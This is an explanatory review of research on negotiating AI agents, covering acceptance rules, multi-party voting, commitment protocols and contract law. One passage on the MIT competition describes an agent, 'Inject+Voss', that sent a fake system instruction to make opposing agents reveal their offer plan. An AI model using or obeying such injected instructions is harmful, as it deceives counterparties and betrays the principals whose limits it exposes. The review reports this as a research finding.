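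Bergemann and colleagues suggest explicitly penalising deals made at a loss, using more varied opponents, and teaching a model to respect its limits before teaching it to maximise its gains. They call their training experiment a pilot study and have not tested these changes. Meanwhile, a designer can have a program calculate the target and the permitted offers, and use the language model only to write the messages.

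### Warmth, dominance and tactics that work only on machines

A competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the agents' messages as well as their offers. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) describes how 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played 180,098 negotiations against one another. In the main round, each agent met every other agent in three settings: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The last two had several issues, so the agents could create value by trading one issue against another.

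The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and *dominance* (assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests). They then related the ratings to the results.

Overall, warm agents earned more for themselves, created more joint value and left the other agent more satisfied, because they reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations that ended in agreement, however, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal and claimed more value in the price negotiations, but they also ran into more deadlocks. In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions and expressed more thanks. Both behaviors were associated with more agreements, while longer conversations were associated with fewer.

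MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two negotiating agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents kept walking away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, but also to use everything it learned to get as much value as it could. It did well on deals, its own gains and the other side's satisfaction.

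This is compatible with the poor results of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer, because an agent can thank the other side and ask about its needs without conceding quickly on price. But the warmth result is a correlation. The participants wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other respects. The satisfaction ratings came from the agents and correlated only moderately (0.58) with human ratings. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will stay at the table however the other behaves.

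Some tactics had no human equivalent. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its role, its priorities, its walk-away points and the other side's likely aims before making offers, and it was instructed to hide this reasoning. People prepare in the same way, but few would do so thoroughly before each of nearly 400 negotiations. Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent what looked like a system instruction telling the other agent to list its opening, middle and final offers. When the other agent later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a question popularised by the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

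Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for opponents' satisfaction, which lowered its overall ranking. A company that meets a supplier only once might not care about the supplier's satisfaction. Vaccaro and colleagues tested only single encounters, so they could not measure whether such an agent loses business later. They also did not systematically compare the tactics that work only on machines.

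### Why three parties may change these results

Every negotiation in both large tests had two parties. Bergemann and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to negotiations with more parties or more issues.

A seller who opens at three times its minimum can come down by any amount. When there are few possible deals, a high opening leaves less room for measured concessions. The warehouse companies have only four possible contracts, and A's next step after P is Q, which is worth 30 points less to A. A high demand is also riskier under a majority rule, because the others can leave the demanding party out, as players often did in the experiment by Miller and colleagues.

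Warmth could matter more with three parties, since more of them can veto a deal. But a friendly concession to one party may come at the expense of another, and an agent that agrees warmly with both may end up with two incompatible partial agreements. The MIT competition could not test these possibilities.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in bargaining games with more than two players. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals that the others often rejected. People and language models earned about the same, though the models traded more conservatively. In that setting, aggression increased earnings despite reducing agreements, whereas o3 got better terms and more deals at the same time. Rejections do less harm to players who can try again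 with a different proposal or partner than to three companies that need one another's signatures on a single lease.

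## Deciding when to accept

An agent that receives an offer above its walk-away value can take it or risk waiting for a better one. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, put the choice into a formula for talks in which having no deal is worth zero:

average result = share of talks that end in a deal × average value of those deals

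An agent that accepts readily gets more deals but worse ones, while an agent that holds out gets better deals but fewer of them.

### Simple rules and a better combination

Most of the agents that Baarslag and colleagues examined used one or more of these tests:

- *next*: accept an offer worth at least as much as the one the agent is about to make;
- *previous*: accept an offer worth at least as much as the agent's own last offer;
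- *constant*: accept an offer worth at least a fixed amount;
- *time*: accept any offer once a set time has passed.

Suppose B's agent has been offered S, worth 48 to B, and is about to propose Q, worth 65. Under *next*, it refuses S. With a constant threshold of 60, it refuses S even on the last turn, and B ends with 45. Under *time*, it eventually accepts S, but it would accept P just as readily, which is worth only 40 to B.

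The most common test was *Next*, under which an agent accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much to the agent as the one it would propose next. This leads to a deal only if someone concedes enough before the deadline. Some designers loosen the test by adding a little to the value of the incoming offer, so that the agent accepts offers slightly worse than its own next one.

Baarslag and colleagues proposed a combined rule. The agent uses *next* throughout, but in the last moments it also accepts an offer that is at least as good as every other offer from the most recent period equal in length to the time left. With two seconds left, for example, it compares the offer with those from the past two seconds, because they are a fair guide to the offers it will receive in the remaining two.

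To compare the rules, the researchers took the bidding methods of three strong agents from the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition and replaced their acceptance rules with 102 variants, one at a time. They tested each variant in 2,520 three-minute negotiations against seven opponents. The four settings ranged from a laptop sale with 27 possible deals to a shopping trip with 1,600. Deal values ran from 0 to 1.

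| Rule | Talks ending in a deal | Average value of a deal | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of 0.9 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| Constant of 0.2 | 100% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Constant of 0.55 (the best constant) | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| Time: anything in the last 5% of the talks | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Previous | 80% | 0.851 | 0.680 |
| Next | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
| Next, loosened | 89% | 0.830 | 0.737 |
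| Combined, switching in the last 2% | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |

The combined rule did about 12 per cent better than plain *next*, but only 3 per cent better than the loosened version, so a designer can get most of the gain from a very small change. It also beat the agents' original rules, which averaged 0.737. The best constant depended on the setting. It was around 0.6 in a negotiation over bicycle parts and between 0.7 and 0.8 in the shopping trip. Near the end, holding out for the best offer of the entire talks did worse than holding out for the best recent one, because a good early offer may never be repeated.

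Two features of the test favoured late acceptance. The opponents could not accept offers, so every deal depended on the agent under test. Failing to reach a deal scored zero, so at the deadline any offer was better than none. If walking away were worth 45 out of 100, the combined rule would need to reject offers below that value.

### How high to aim when few offers remain

Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, worked out the best rule for when to accept, for an agent that can predict how the other side's offers will vary. They treated offers as partly random because an opponent that does not know an agent's preferences cannot reliably make concessions that benefit that agent. In the 2011 competition, only a quarter of moves gave the other side a better offer than the one before.

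In the simplest case every offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and an agent cannot go back to an offer it has refused. The calculation starts from the end:

1. If no more offers will come, the agent should accept anything, because refusing leaves it with 0.
2. If one more offer will come, waiting is worth 0.5 on average. The agent should accept 0.5 or more.
3. If two more will come, the next one has an even chance of reaching 0.5, in which case the agent accepts it and gets 0.75 on average. Otherwise the agent waits for the last offer, worth 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625, and the agent should accept 0.625 or more.

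If *v* is the cut-off with one fewer offer to come, the cut-off is ½ + ½v². This gives 0.695 with three offers to come and 0.861 with ten. If the agent has a walk-away value, that value replaces 0 as the cut-off for the last offer. An agent that gets 0.45 without a deal has cut-offs of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.68 with zero, one and two offers to come, instead of 0, 0.5 and 0.625.

The falling cut-off has the largest advantage over a fixed threshold when there are few offers. With two offers in total, an agent using the falling cut-off gets 0.625 on average, compared with 0.593 using the best fixed threshold. With 100 offers, the averages are 0.981 and 0.969. The advantage with few offers matters for language models, which may exchange only a handful of offers in a negotiation.

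Real opponents concede over time, so the agent has to forecast their offers. Baarslag and Hindriks fitted a statistical curve to the opponent's past offers and tested the method against agents that follow concession curves. A version that treated the forecasts as accurate set its targets too high. A more cautious version, which assumed that each future offer could fall anywhere between zero and an estimated maximum, beat all the other rules that lacked inside information, though by small margins. The model doesn't account for the other side's response to a refusal, which may be to harden its position, soften it, or accept the counter-offer.

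### What changes with three parties

With two parties, acceptance ends the negotiation. With more than two, under the turn-taking protocol SAOP, every agent must accept an offer, so an earlier acceptance only keeps the offer open until the next agent responds, and the last agent to respond decides whether it becomes an agreement. If B accepts offer Q and C then replaces it with S, B has only shown the others that it is willing to accept Q.

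Suppose C offers S, A accepts it, and B has to respond. If B accepts, it gets 48. If B refuses, it has a chance *p* of getting Q, worth 65, and otherwise there is no deal and it gets 45. Refusing is then worth 45 + 20*p* on average, which is more than 48 if *p* is above 0.15.

In a two-party negotiation, a 30 per cent chance that the other side will agree to Q would be enough to justify refusing S. But B needs two others to agree. If each independently has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, *p* is only 0.09, and B should accept S. The *next* test compares S with the full value of Q, without accounting for *p*.

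B has more reason to refuse S now if S is likely to come back. If refusing gives a 5 per cent chance of Q and an 80 per cent chance of S later, B's expected surplus is 0.05 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, slightly more than the 3 it gets by accepting now.

Whether an agent should accept can depend on the turn limit, because A makes the last useful offer under a 12-turn limit and C makes it under an 11-turn limit. Suppose C offers S on turn 6, A accepts on turn 7, and B responds on turn 8. With 12 turns, B should refuse and offer Q. Even if C offers S again, A can return to Q on turn 10, and if A accepts S instead, B can still accept it on turn 11. With 11 turns, B should accept S, because C will insist on it. Refusing would gain B nothing and could lose B its 3 points if anything goes wrong.

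Baarslag and colleagues suggest that when a mediator puts drafts to a vote, it may be enough for agents to accept anything above their walk-away values. B would then get S whenever the mediator drafted S first, as in the earlier single-draft example.

### Votes that decide and votes that do not

When agents vote at the same time and all must agree, S fails whatever B does unless A and C both accept. B should therefore vote as if they had, no matter how likely that is. In the last round, B would compare 48 with 45 and accept.

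An agent can easily make the mistake of thinking that rejecting a deal does no harm because the deal will fail anyway. If A and B both reason this way about S in the last round, they both reject it, as the voters do in Haller's strategies, and S fails even though neither would have lost anything by accepting.

In the five-party games of Sarker and colleagues, a deal needed four votes, including the proposer's, and one party secretly wanted no deal. A voter's choice therefore decided the outcome only when exactly one of the other three voters rejected. One agent rejected a proposal because it expected City and Safety to reject it, but City accepted, and the proposal failed. Another agent wrote that a distrusted party would probably reject, leading to "failure regardless of my vote".

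Agents also held out too long. In the main setting, two of the four honest agents had instructions to bargain hard by aiming above their walk-away values and conceding only when the others seemed to have little more to give. With no record of whom to trust, hard bargainers rejected 72 per cent of the proposals that were good enough for them when running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 81 per cent when running on Grok 4.1 Fast. When an honest agent proposed a deal that suited all four honest parties, the deal passed only 9 per cent of the time with Gemini and 11 per cent with Grok.

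Every game contained such a deal, yet only 47 per cent of the Gemini games and 41.5 per cent of the Grok games ended in agreement. Agreements took between 12 and 13 of the 15 rounds on average. One agent refused an offer in round 8 because it was "way too early to settle". But with five parties taking turns, the seven remaining rounds gave each party only one or two more proposals. A cut-off that fell with the number of proposals left, rather than the number of rounds left, would have made these agents more willing to settle.

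### Three players trading chips

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian and colleagues used a game where accepting one offer can rule out a better one. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value for each of the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. The players take turns proposing a swap, such as four red chips for three blue ones, until each has made three proposals. The other two players respond to each proposal at the same time. One acceptance is enough for a trade, and if both accept, a random draw decides which of them trades.

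In the study, 216 people based in the United States played 144 games with two, three or four colours. Each person played two games and kept the gains from one of them as a bonus. The researchers replayed the same starting positions with three copies of GPT-4o, three copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, or three *Bayesian agents*. A Bayesian agent is a hand-written program that starts with every set of values the other players might have and rules some out after each acceptance or refusal. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself and accepts any trade that leaves it better off.

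The table shows the players' total gains as a share of the largest total that a planner who knew every value could have achieved without making anyone worse off.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

In the three-colour game, people usually asked for about as many chips as they gave. GPT-4o's successful proposals gave away 1.8 chips for each one received. They earned the proposer $0.44 on average, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for the Bayesian agents. The other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted its cautious offers, while the Bayesian agents' demands were often refused.

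The Bayesian agents probably did best because they found larger trades that moved chips to the players who valued them most. Tough demands alone cannot explain the result. All three players in a group were of the same type, so any player who gained through better terms did so at another's expense. The Bayesian agents also met only opponents that accept any gain, however small. People often reject offers that seem unfair, and the researchers doubt that the strategy would work in real negotiations that depend on trust.

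The game also produced examples of players accepting too early or refusing too much. On the first turn of one game, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue for ten red, a swap that would have earned $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. Later in the same game, a different player turned down a gain of $0.10 and never got a chance to make it up. GPT-4o often committed its chips early and missed better trades.

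### Do newer models hold out for longer?

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried two smaller, newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and found their proposals even more cautious. About 90 per cent of the proposals from these two models swapped one chip for one other.

In two-party negotiations, stronger models have been found to bargain for longer and capture more of the possible gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and price of a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the three strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) took 3.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 for the three weakest. The strongest three always reached a deal and captured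 98.9 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest three.

Holding out also won better terms. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average as a seller facing the smaller GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini earned $680 and settled 0.43 rounds sooner.

The strong models did not account well for the value lost by waiting, however. Perfectly rational players would have needed 1.25 rounds on average. When Liang and Xu counted the value lost in each extra round, the strongest models kept 65.3 per cent of the possible gain and the weakest 65.4 per cent, so the delay had cancelled out the strong models' advantage. If delay greatly reduces the value of a deal, a designer should therefore have a program compute the cut-off from the value lost in each round.

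### Accepting less than the walk-away value

The most basic mistake is to accept a deal that is worse than no deal. Its frequency varies enormously with the model:

| Test | Models | Share with a party accepting less than its walk-away value |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu, two parties | Three strongest | 0.0% of negotiations |
| | Three in the middle | 0.6% |
| | Three weakest | 19.2% |
| Sarker and colleagues, five parties | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 0% of agreements |
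| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.5% |
| | GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 14.7% |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 45.9% |
| | GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 67.8% |

In the price negotiations of Bergemann and colleagues, the rate was below 1 per cent when a worthwhile deal existed. When no such deal existed, it reached 2.3 per cent for one model acting as a seller.

Reasoning before answering makes the largest difference to whether a model accepts a loss-making deal. Liang and Xu instructed all their models to refuse such deals. Among the weakest models, the two that could not reason first still accepted them in 36.2 and 20.0 per cent of negotiations, compared with 2.9 per cent for the one that could. Most of the errors were miscalculations. In 109 of 138 cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The buyer's calculation is harder than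 the seller's because it depends on uncertain demand.

Some models decide whether to accept an offer without regard to their alternative, meaning what they would get by refusing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave twelve models a fixed series of offers and varied the alternative. Only one refused exactly the offers worth less than its alternative. Another accepted every offer, taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. Two models rejected almost every offer in a version where accepting was always the better choice.

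A short program between the model and the other parties prevents acceptance below the walk-away value:

```
when the model tries to accept or propose a contract:
    if its utility is below the walk-away value:
        block the move and tell the model why
    otherwise:
        send it
```

The program must check its own proposals against the walk-away value, as well as the offers it accepts, because under SAOP a proposer counts as having accepted its own offer. The same check can enforce other limits. *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating language models, assigns a value of minus infinity to outcomes that a party would never accept, so comparing an offer with the walk-away value also rules those out. The program must raise the walk-away value when the principal gets a better alternative.

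When the three strongest models negotiated with one another, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Liang and Xu consider instructions alone sufficient for the stronger models, but a check for such deals adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out.

The check works only if the agent's moves are typed messages and the program has the right figures. In Liang and Xu's game, for example, it would need the buyer's demand forecast to calculate expected earnings. Blocked moves should also stay private, because the other parties could otherwise find the agent's walk-away value by lowering their offers until the program stepped in. The check would still let B's agent accept S on the first turn, so the agent also needs a rule for when to wait.

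## Making an accepted deal binding

An agent that accepts an offer has only sent a message. The other agents may not have received it yet, or may have since changed their position. Research platforms avoid this problem because one program receives every move in order, but agents that run on different companies' computers often have no such program.

Suppose C's agent offers Q until noon. B's agent accepts two seconds before noon. One second later, C's agent withdraws the offer so that it can press for S. B's acceptance reaches C just after noon. B's records show a deal, while C's show a withdrawn offer and a late reply, and both are accurate. To prevent such a dispute, the protocol has to state whether an acceptance counts when it is sent or when it arrives, whose clock decides, and whether an agent may withdraw an offer before it expires.

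With three parties, some may also sign while others do not. If A and B have signed Q but C has not, A and B can wait without knowing how long C will take, or make other plans and risk C's signature arriving afterwards. They need a procedure under which the deal binds all three companies or none of them.

### Two-phase commit for three agents

Database engineers had the same problem with changes that must happen on several machines or on none, such as a transfer between two banks. The classic solution is *two-phase commit*. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes it step by step. A coordinator collects promises from the participants before anyone acts. Each participant can drop out until it declares itself *prepared*. After that, it can't drop out on its own and must carry out the deal if the coordinator tells it to.

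Here is how the warehouse companies could use it to sign Q:

1. A's agent checks that it can sign Q, records its promise where a crash cannot erase it, and sends "prepared" to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator asks B and C to prepare.
3. B and C make the same check, record their promises and reply "prepared".
4. The coordinator now has all three promises. It records its decision and sends "commit" to each company.

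This takes 3N − 1 messages for N participants, or eight messages for three. The result is reliable because a participant that has committed or cancelled never changes its state, and no participant can commit if another cancels.

What happens when an agent falls silent depends on the moment:

| Who falls silent | Result |
|---|---|
| C, before declaring itself prepared | The coordinator reaches its time limit and cancels, and all three keep their old storage |
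| C, after declaring itself prepared | The deal goes ahead, and C learns this when it returns |
| The coordinator, before everyone has prepared | Agents that have not prepared can still drop out, but prepared ones must wait |
| The coordinator, after everyone has prepared | Nobody can tell whether the deal stands, and all three must wait |

The last case is the main weakness of the method. A prepared agent cannot sign a different lease, because Q may already bind it, and it cannot give notice on its old storage, because the coordinator may have cancelled. Gray and Lamport address this by using several coordinators. With three, the procedure continues as long as any two are working, but it needs more messages. A theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson implies that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail, no fixed procedure can guarantee both a consistent outcome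 and an eventual decision. Every practical version therefore relies on time limits.

Gray and Lamport also assume that machines may stop but never act wrongly, whereas companies with conflicting interests may use the protocol to their own advantage. Once A and B have prepared, they cannot withdraw, but C's agent can use the remaining time to look for a better building and cancel if it finds one. It can also refuse to prepare unless the others switch to S. A short time limit reduces this advantage, as does having all three prepare at once without waiting for a request, which also cuts the number of messages to six.

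A dishonest coordinator could tell A that the deal stands and B that it does not. To make this harder, each agent can sign its promise, and the coordinator can forward all three signatures with its decision. An agent that holds them can then prove that the deal was made. The coordinator could still withhold the signatures, so it should have no stake in which contract passes.

### One truck promised to three buyers

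A bidder that answers several buyers at once can end up with more commitments than it can honour. As Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001) describe in *The Eager Bidder Problem*, reserving resources early risks holding them for a buyer that chooses someone else, while reserving them late risks promising them twice.

Suppose a carrier with one truck receives calls from three buyers, and each buyer accepts a third of the bids it gets, independently of the others. The carrier's results depend on its policy:

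| Policy | Chance that the truck gets a job | Chance of promising the truck more than once |
|---|---|---|
| A binding bid to one buyer | 33% | 0% |
| Binding bids to all three | 70% | 26% |
| Provisional bids to all three, with a later confirmation | 70% | 0% |

Cautious bidding also hurts buyers. Schillo, Fischer and Knabe (2001), in *The Contract-Net with Confirmation Protocol*, consider 100 buyers with one task each and 100 providers that can each do one task. If every provider sends a single bid, each has about a 64 per cent chance of winning, so more than a third of the providers stay idle and as many buyers receive no bid.

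One fix is to give each bid an expiry time. The carrier can offer the truck to the first buyer until 10:00, to the second from 10:00 to 10:05, and to the third after that. This prevents double booking, but it is slow and hurts buyers who need time to compare bids.

Schillo and colleagues' repair is to make the Contract Net's bids provisional. The buyer asks for confirmation before awarding the task:

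```
buyer collects provisional bids until the first deadline
buyer sorts the bids from best to worst
for each bid, starting with the best:
    buyer asks the bidder to confirm
    bidder answers agree:              the bid now binds it; stop
    bidder answers refuse, or is
      silent until a second deadline:  go on to the next bid
buyer rejects the remaining bidders
```

Only one bidder ever commits. If the best bidder agrees, the procedure takes two more messages than the Contract Net. If all n bidders refuse, it takes 2n more. The second deadline keeps one silent bidder from blocking the rest.

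But this flexibility makes careless bidding easier. A carrier can bid for every job on the market and confirm only the most profitable ones, leaving some buyers with one refusal after another. A buyer can protect itself by recording how often each carrier refuses or by charging a small fee for each refusal.

Binding only one side can also put that side at a disadvantage. If a seller must hold its offer open until the buyer has finished all its other talks, the buyer can shop around while the seller cannot. *An Extended Protocol for Multiple-Issue Concurrent Negotiation* (2005) adapts two-phase commit to markets where both buyers and sellers hold several conversations at once. An agent that likes an offer sends "pre-accept" to the agent that made it and "pre-reject" to the others. The pre-accepted agent replies with a formal proposal, and the others can improve their offers. The first agent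 then makes its final decision to accept or reject.

Because there are two stages, a seller could make a generous first offer to drive off its rivals and then make a worse formal proposal. The protocol therefore rejects any formal proposal worse than the pre-accepted offer, and the best rival takes the seller's place.

### How language-model agents mark a commitment

Typed messages distinguish acceptances from ordinary conversation. To be binding, an acceptance must also identify its sender, refer to one exact contract, and count only once even if the network delivers it twice.

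Recent designs for agent communication address some of these points. *LLM-X* (2026) uses typed messages for calls, offers, acceptances, rejections and acknowledgements, and a gateway checks each agent's identity and the form of its messages. An acknowledgement shows that a message arrived, but not that every other party has accepted. *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* (2025) proposes signed messages with unique transaction numbers, so that a program that receives the same acceptance twice acts on it only once. It also proposes support for two-phase commit.

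The agents should sign a *hash* of the full contract, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. If B and C sign only the letter Q, and C's copy of the contract states a higher rent, both signatures are valid but the agents haven't agreed to the same terms. A hash can also commit an agent to a secret value before the agent reveals it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* (2026) specifies a sealed-bid auction in which each bidder sends the auctioneer its bid with a commitment hash and later reveals the bid with a random number, so that others can check that nobody changed it.

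Matching signatures do not prove that the agents followed a sound procedure. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found this in their own system for committees of language models, described in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*. In their example, eight honest agents judged a claim and voted five to three that the evidence was "insufficient". Two dishonest agents joined the minority, which made the vote five to five. The published tie-breaking rule favoured the minority's answer, so the system issued a valid certificate for it. The fix took four lines of code. Negotiators should check the rules for ties, deadlines and missing votes as carefully as the signatures.

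#### GenCoord: acceptance, commitment and fulfilment

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit treatment of commitment between language-model agents. It tests pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents share a goal, but each knows something the other does not. For example, one may know that a customer wants a crafting table, while the other knows which of them is supposed to build it.

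A proposal lists the sender's own work and the work it requests from its partner, such as "I fetch and deliver eight planks, and you make the table". In the version with feedback, the partner can accept, reject, or make a counter-offer by naming one permitted alternative. The first agent then sends a revised proposal that respects the reply. A commitment exists only once a fixed program has confirmed that the agents, items, quantities and order of work fit together, and a rejection creates no commitment.

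The commitment also states when each duty begins. The sender's duty to deliver the planks begins immediately. The receiver owes the finished table only after a program has checked the inventories and confirmed that the planks arrived. The three warehouse companies could similarly agree that the duty to give notice on their old storage begins only when all three signatures have arrived.

Zhu and colleagues compared three message formats: a compact code, the same content in a longer labelled format called JSON, and ordinary conversation. They used a small model they had trained themselves and a larger model from DeepSeek.

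| Model | Message format | Tasks completed | Median time to a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local model | Compact code | 128 of 128 | 2.27 s |
| | JSON | 128 of 128 | 7.07 s |
| | Conversation | 128 of 128 | 7.13 s |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compact code | 768 of 768 | 4.38 s |
| | Conversation | 766 of 768 | 5.52 s |

The compact code made the agents faster but hardly more reliable. The labelled format was as slow as conversation, so the speedup came from shorter messages, not from structure itself. The DeepSeek agents that conversed also had to submit structured proposals and acceptances with explicit markers, so the experiment does not show how agents would perform without any commit markers.

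A binding deal is not necessarily a good one. In another test, the partner's correct reply was replaced with the wrong alternative. In 480 trials the DeepSeek agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, yet they never completed the original task. With correct replies, they succeeded in 86 to 87 per cent of trials. A designer should therefore record separately whether the agents formed a deal, whether they carried it out, and whether it served their principals.

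These agents wanted the same result, had no reason to break a promise, and used a network that always delivered their messages. Between rival agents, an "accept" reply would also need a signature and a remedy for breach to be binding.

#### Holding back the consequences

An agent with access to email, banking and booking tools can do damage before a deal is complete. For example, it might cancel the old storage as soon as A and B accept, and then C might refuse. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system for tool-using agents that treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent prepares its actions, but the system holds back any effect on the outside world. The system then checks that the agent has the authority to act and that the combined effects meet the task's constraints, and either releases all the effects or cancels them.

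For the warehouse deal, the notice letters, the deposit and the booking of a removal firm would come only after the third signature. Some actions, such as paying for a survey of the building, may have to happen earlier. The system can only compensate for these afterwards, so the companies should agree beforehand who pays if the deal falls through.

### Who gave the agent authority, and whom the deal binds

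A signature shows which agent sent a message but not what its principal allowed it to do. A *mandate* is a statement of the agent's authority that the principal signs and others can verify. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses mandates for purchases. The buyer signs the exact basket and price if present. If the buyer will be away, they sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a time limit, and the agent may buy once those conditions are met.

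Such conditions are harmless when a shop has a fixed price, but in a negotiation they can reveal a party's private limits. If A's mandate states the highest rent A will pay, B and C can read that limit before the talks begin. It is better for a program that A controls to check each move against the limits, and for A to issue a mandate for one exact contract at the end. If nobody at A is available to sign, a trusted third party could check the limits and confirm only that the contract is within them.

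The law generally attributes an agent's actions to the person or company that uses it. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national laws from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under its Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions, and otherwise an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. So if C's agent accepts Q, the contract binds C, even if nobody at C has read it.

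Under the optional Article 8, as UNCITRAL drafted it, if the party behind a system could not reasonably have expected an automated action, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party cannot rely on the action. Suppose the landlord's agent confuses yearly and monthly rent and offers the warehouse at a twelfth of the normal price. If the companies know the local rents, they probably cannot hold the landlord to the offer. An unusually generous but plausible discount would be a harder case. The rule is also harder to apply when agents act on both sides, because perhaps nobody considered the offer before the contract existed.

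National laws covered contracts made by simpler programs long before language models existed. Under the United States Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, a contract does not lose its legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind. The act does not specify when an action is attributable, so a company could still argue that it is not bound because a stranger had taken over its agent.

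Companies that expect to make frequent deals with each other can settle such questions in advance. The European Law Institute's *Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* provide for a framework agreement that governs later automated transactions between the same parties. The warehouse companies could use one to specify which messages are binding, which keys each agent signs with, and what happens when one of them withdraws. The law may also require a contract to take a particular form. In England, a lease for more than three years needs a deed, so three agents could not complete a five-year lease just by exchanging acceptances.

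### Paying for the right to withdraw

A fully binding deal prevents a party from switching to a much better one it may find a week later. The parties can instead write a contract whose terms depend on future events, but they may not foresee every event, the list of events can become unmanageable, and a party may lie about an event that only it observes.

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes a simpler method. The contract sets a *decommitment* penalty for each party, and either party can withdraw by paying its penalty to the other, without having to prove its reason. A very high penalty makes the contract fully binding, a penalty of zero makes it meaningless, and penalties in between give intermediate degrees of commitment.

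One of their examples shows how this can make a deal possible. Suppose a buyer wants a carrier to move a load. If the buyer waits for other offers, its best price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so it expects to pay 50. The carrier has only one truck, and if it waits, its best fee is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 110, so it expects to earn 55. Under a fully binding contract, the buyer will pay at most 50 and the carrier wants at least 55, so they can't agree on a price.

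Suppose the price is now 52.5, and the penalty for withdrawing is 30 for the buyer and 20 for the carrier. Each party later learns its own alternative but not the other's. The carrier decides first whether to withdraw, and then the buyer decides.

The buyer withdraws if its alternative price plus 30 is less than 52.5, so the alternative must be below 22.5. The carrier withdraws only if it can earn more than 87.0 elsewhere. The possible outcomes are:

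| Outcome | Chance | Buyer's average cost | Carrier's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier withdraws and pays 20 | 20.9% | 30.0 | 78.5 |
| The buyer withdraws and pays 30 | 17.8% | 41.3 | 73.5 |
| The contract stands | 61.3% | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Average over all outcomes | | 45.8 | 61.7 |

The buyer pays 4.2 less than without a contract, and the carrier earns 6.7 more. Both gain because each can switch when it finds a much better alternative, and the penalty gives the other party a share of that gain. The penalty doesn't have to be set precisely. If only the buyer can withdraw, any penalty from 2.5 to about 30 makes the deal worthwhile for both sides, and if only the carrier can, the range is 2.5 to about 34.

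The method can also improve deals that were already possible. Sandholm and Lesser prove that for any fully binding contract, some contract with penalties gives both parties more. This holds when the alternatives have known limits and there is a chance that one party's alternative will turn out better than what the other expects from its own. In the example, this means a chance that the buyer finds a price below 55, the fee the carrier expects elsewhere.

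### Why agents withdraw less often than they should

The carrier's threshold is 87.0, although any alternative worth more than 72.5 would leave it with more than the contract price after the withdrawal penalty of 20. The threshold is higher because the carrier hopes that the buyer will withdraw first, which would free the carrier without a penalty and bring it 30.

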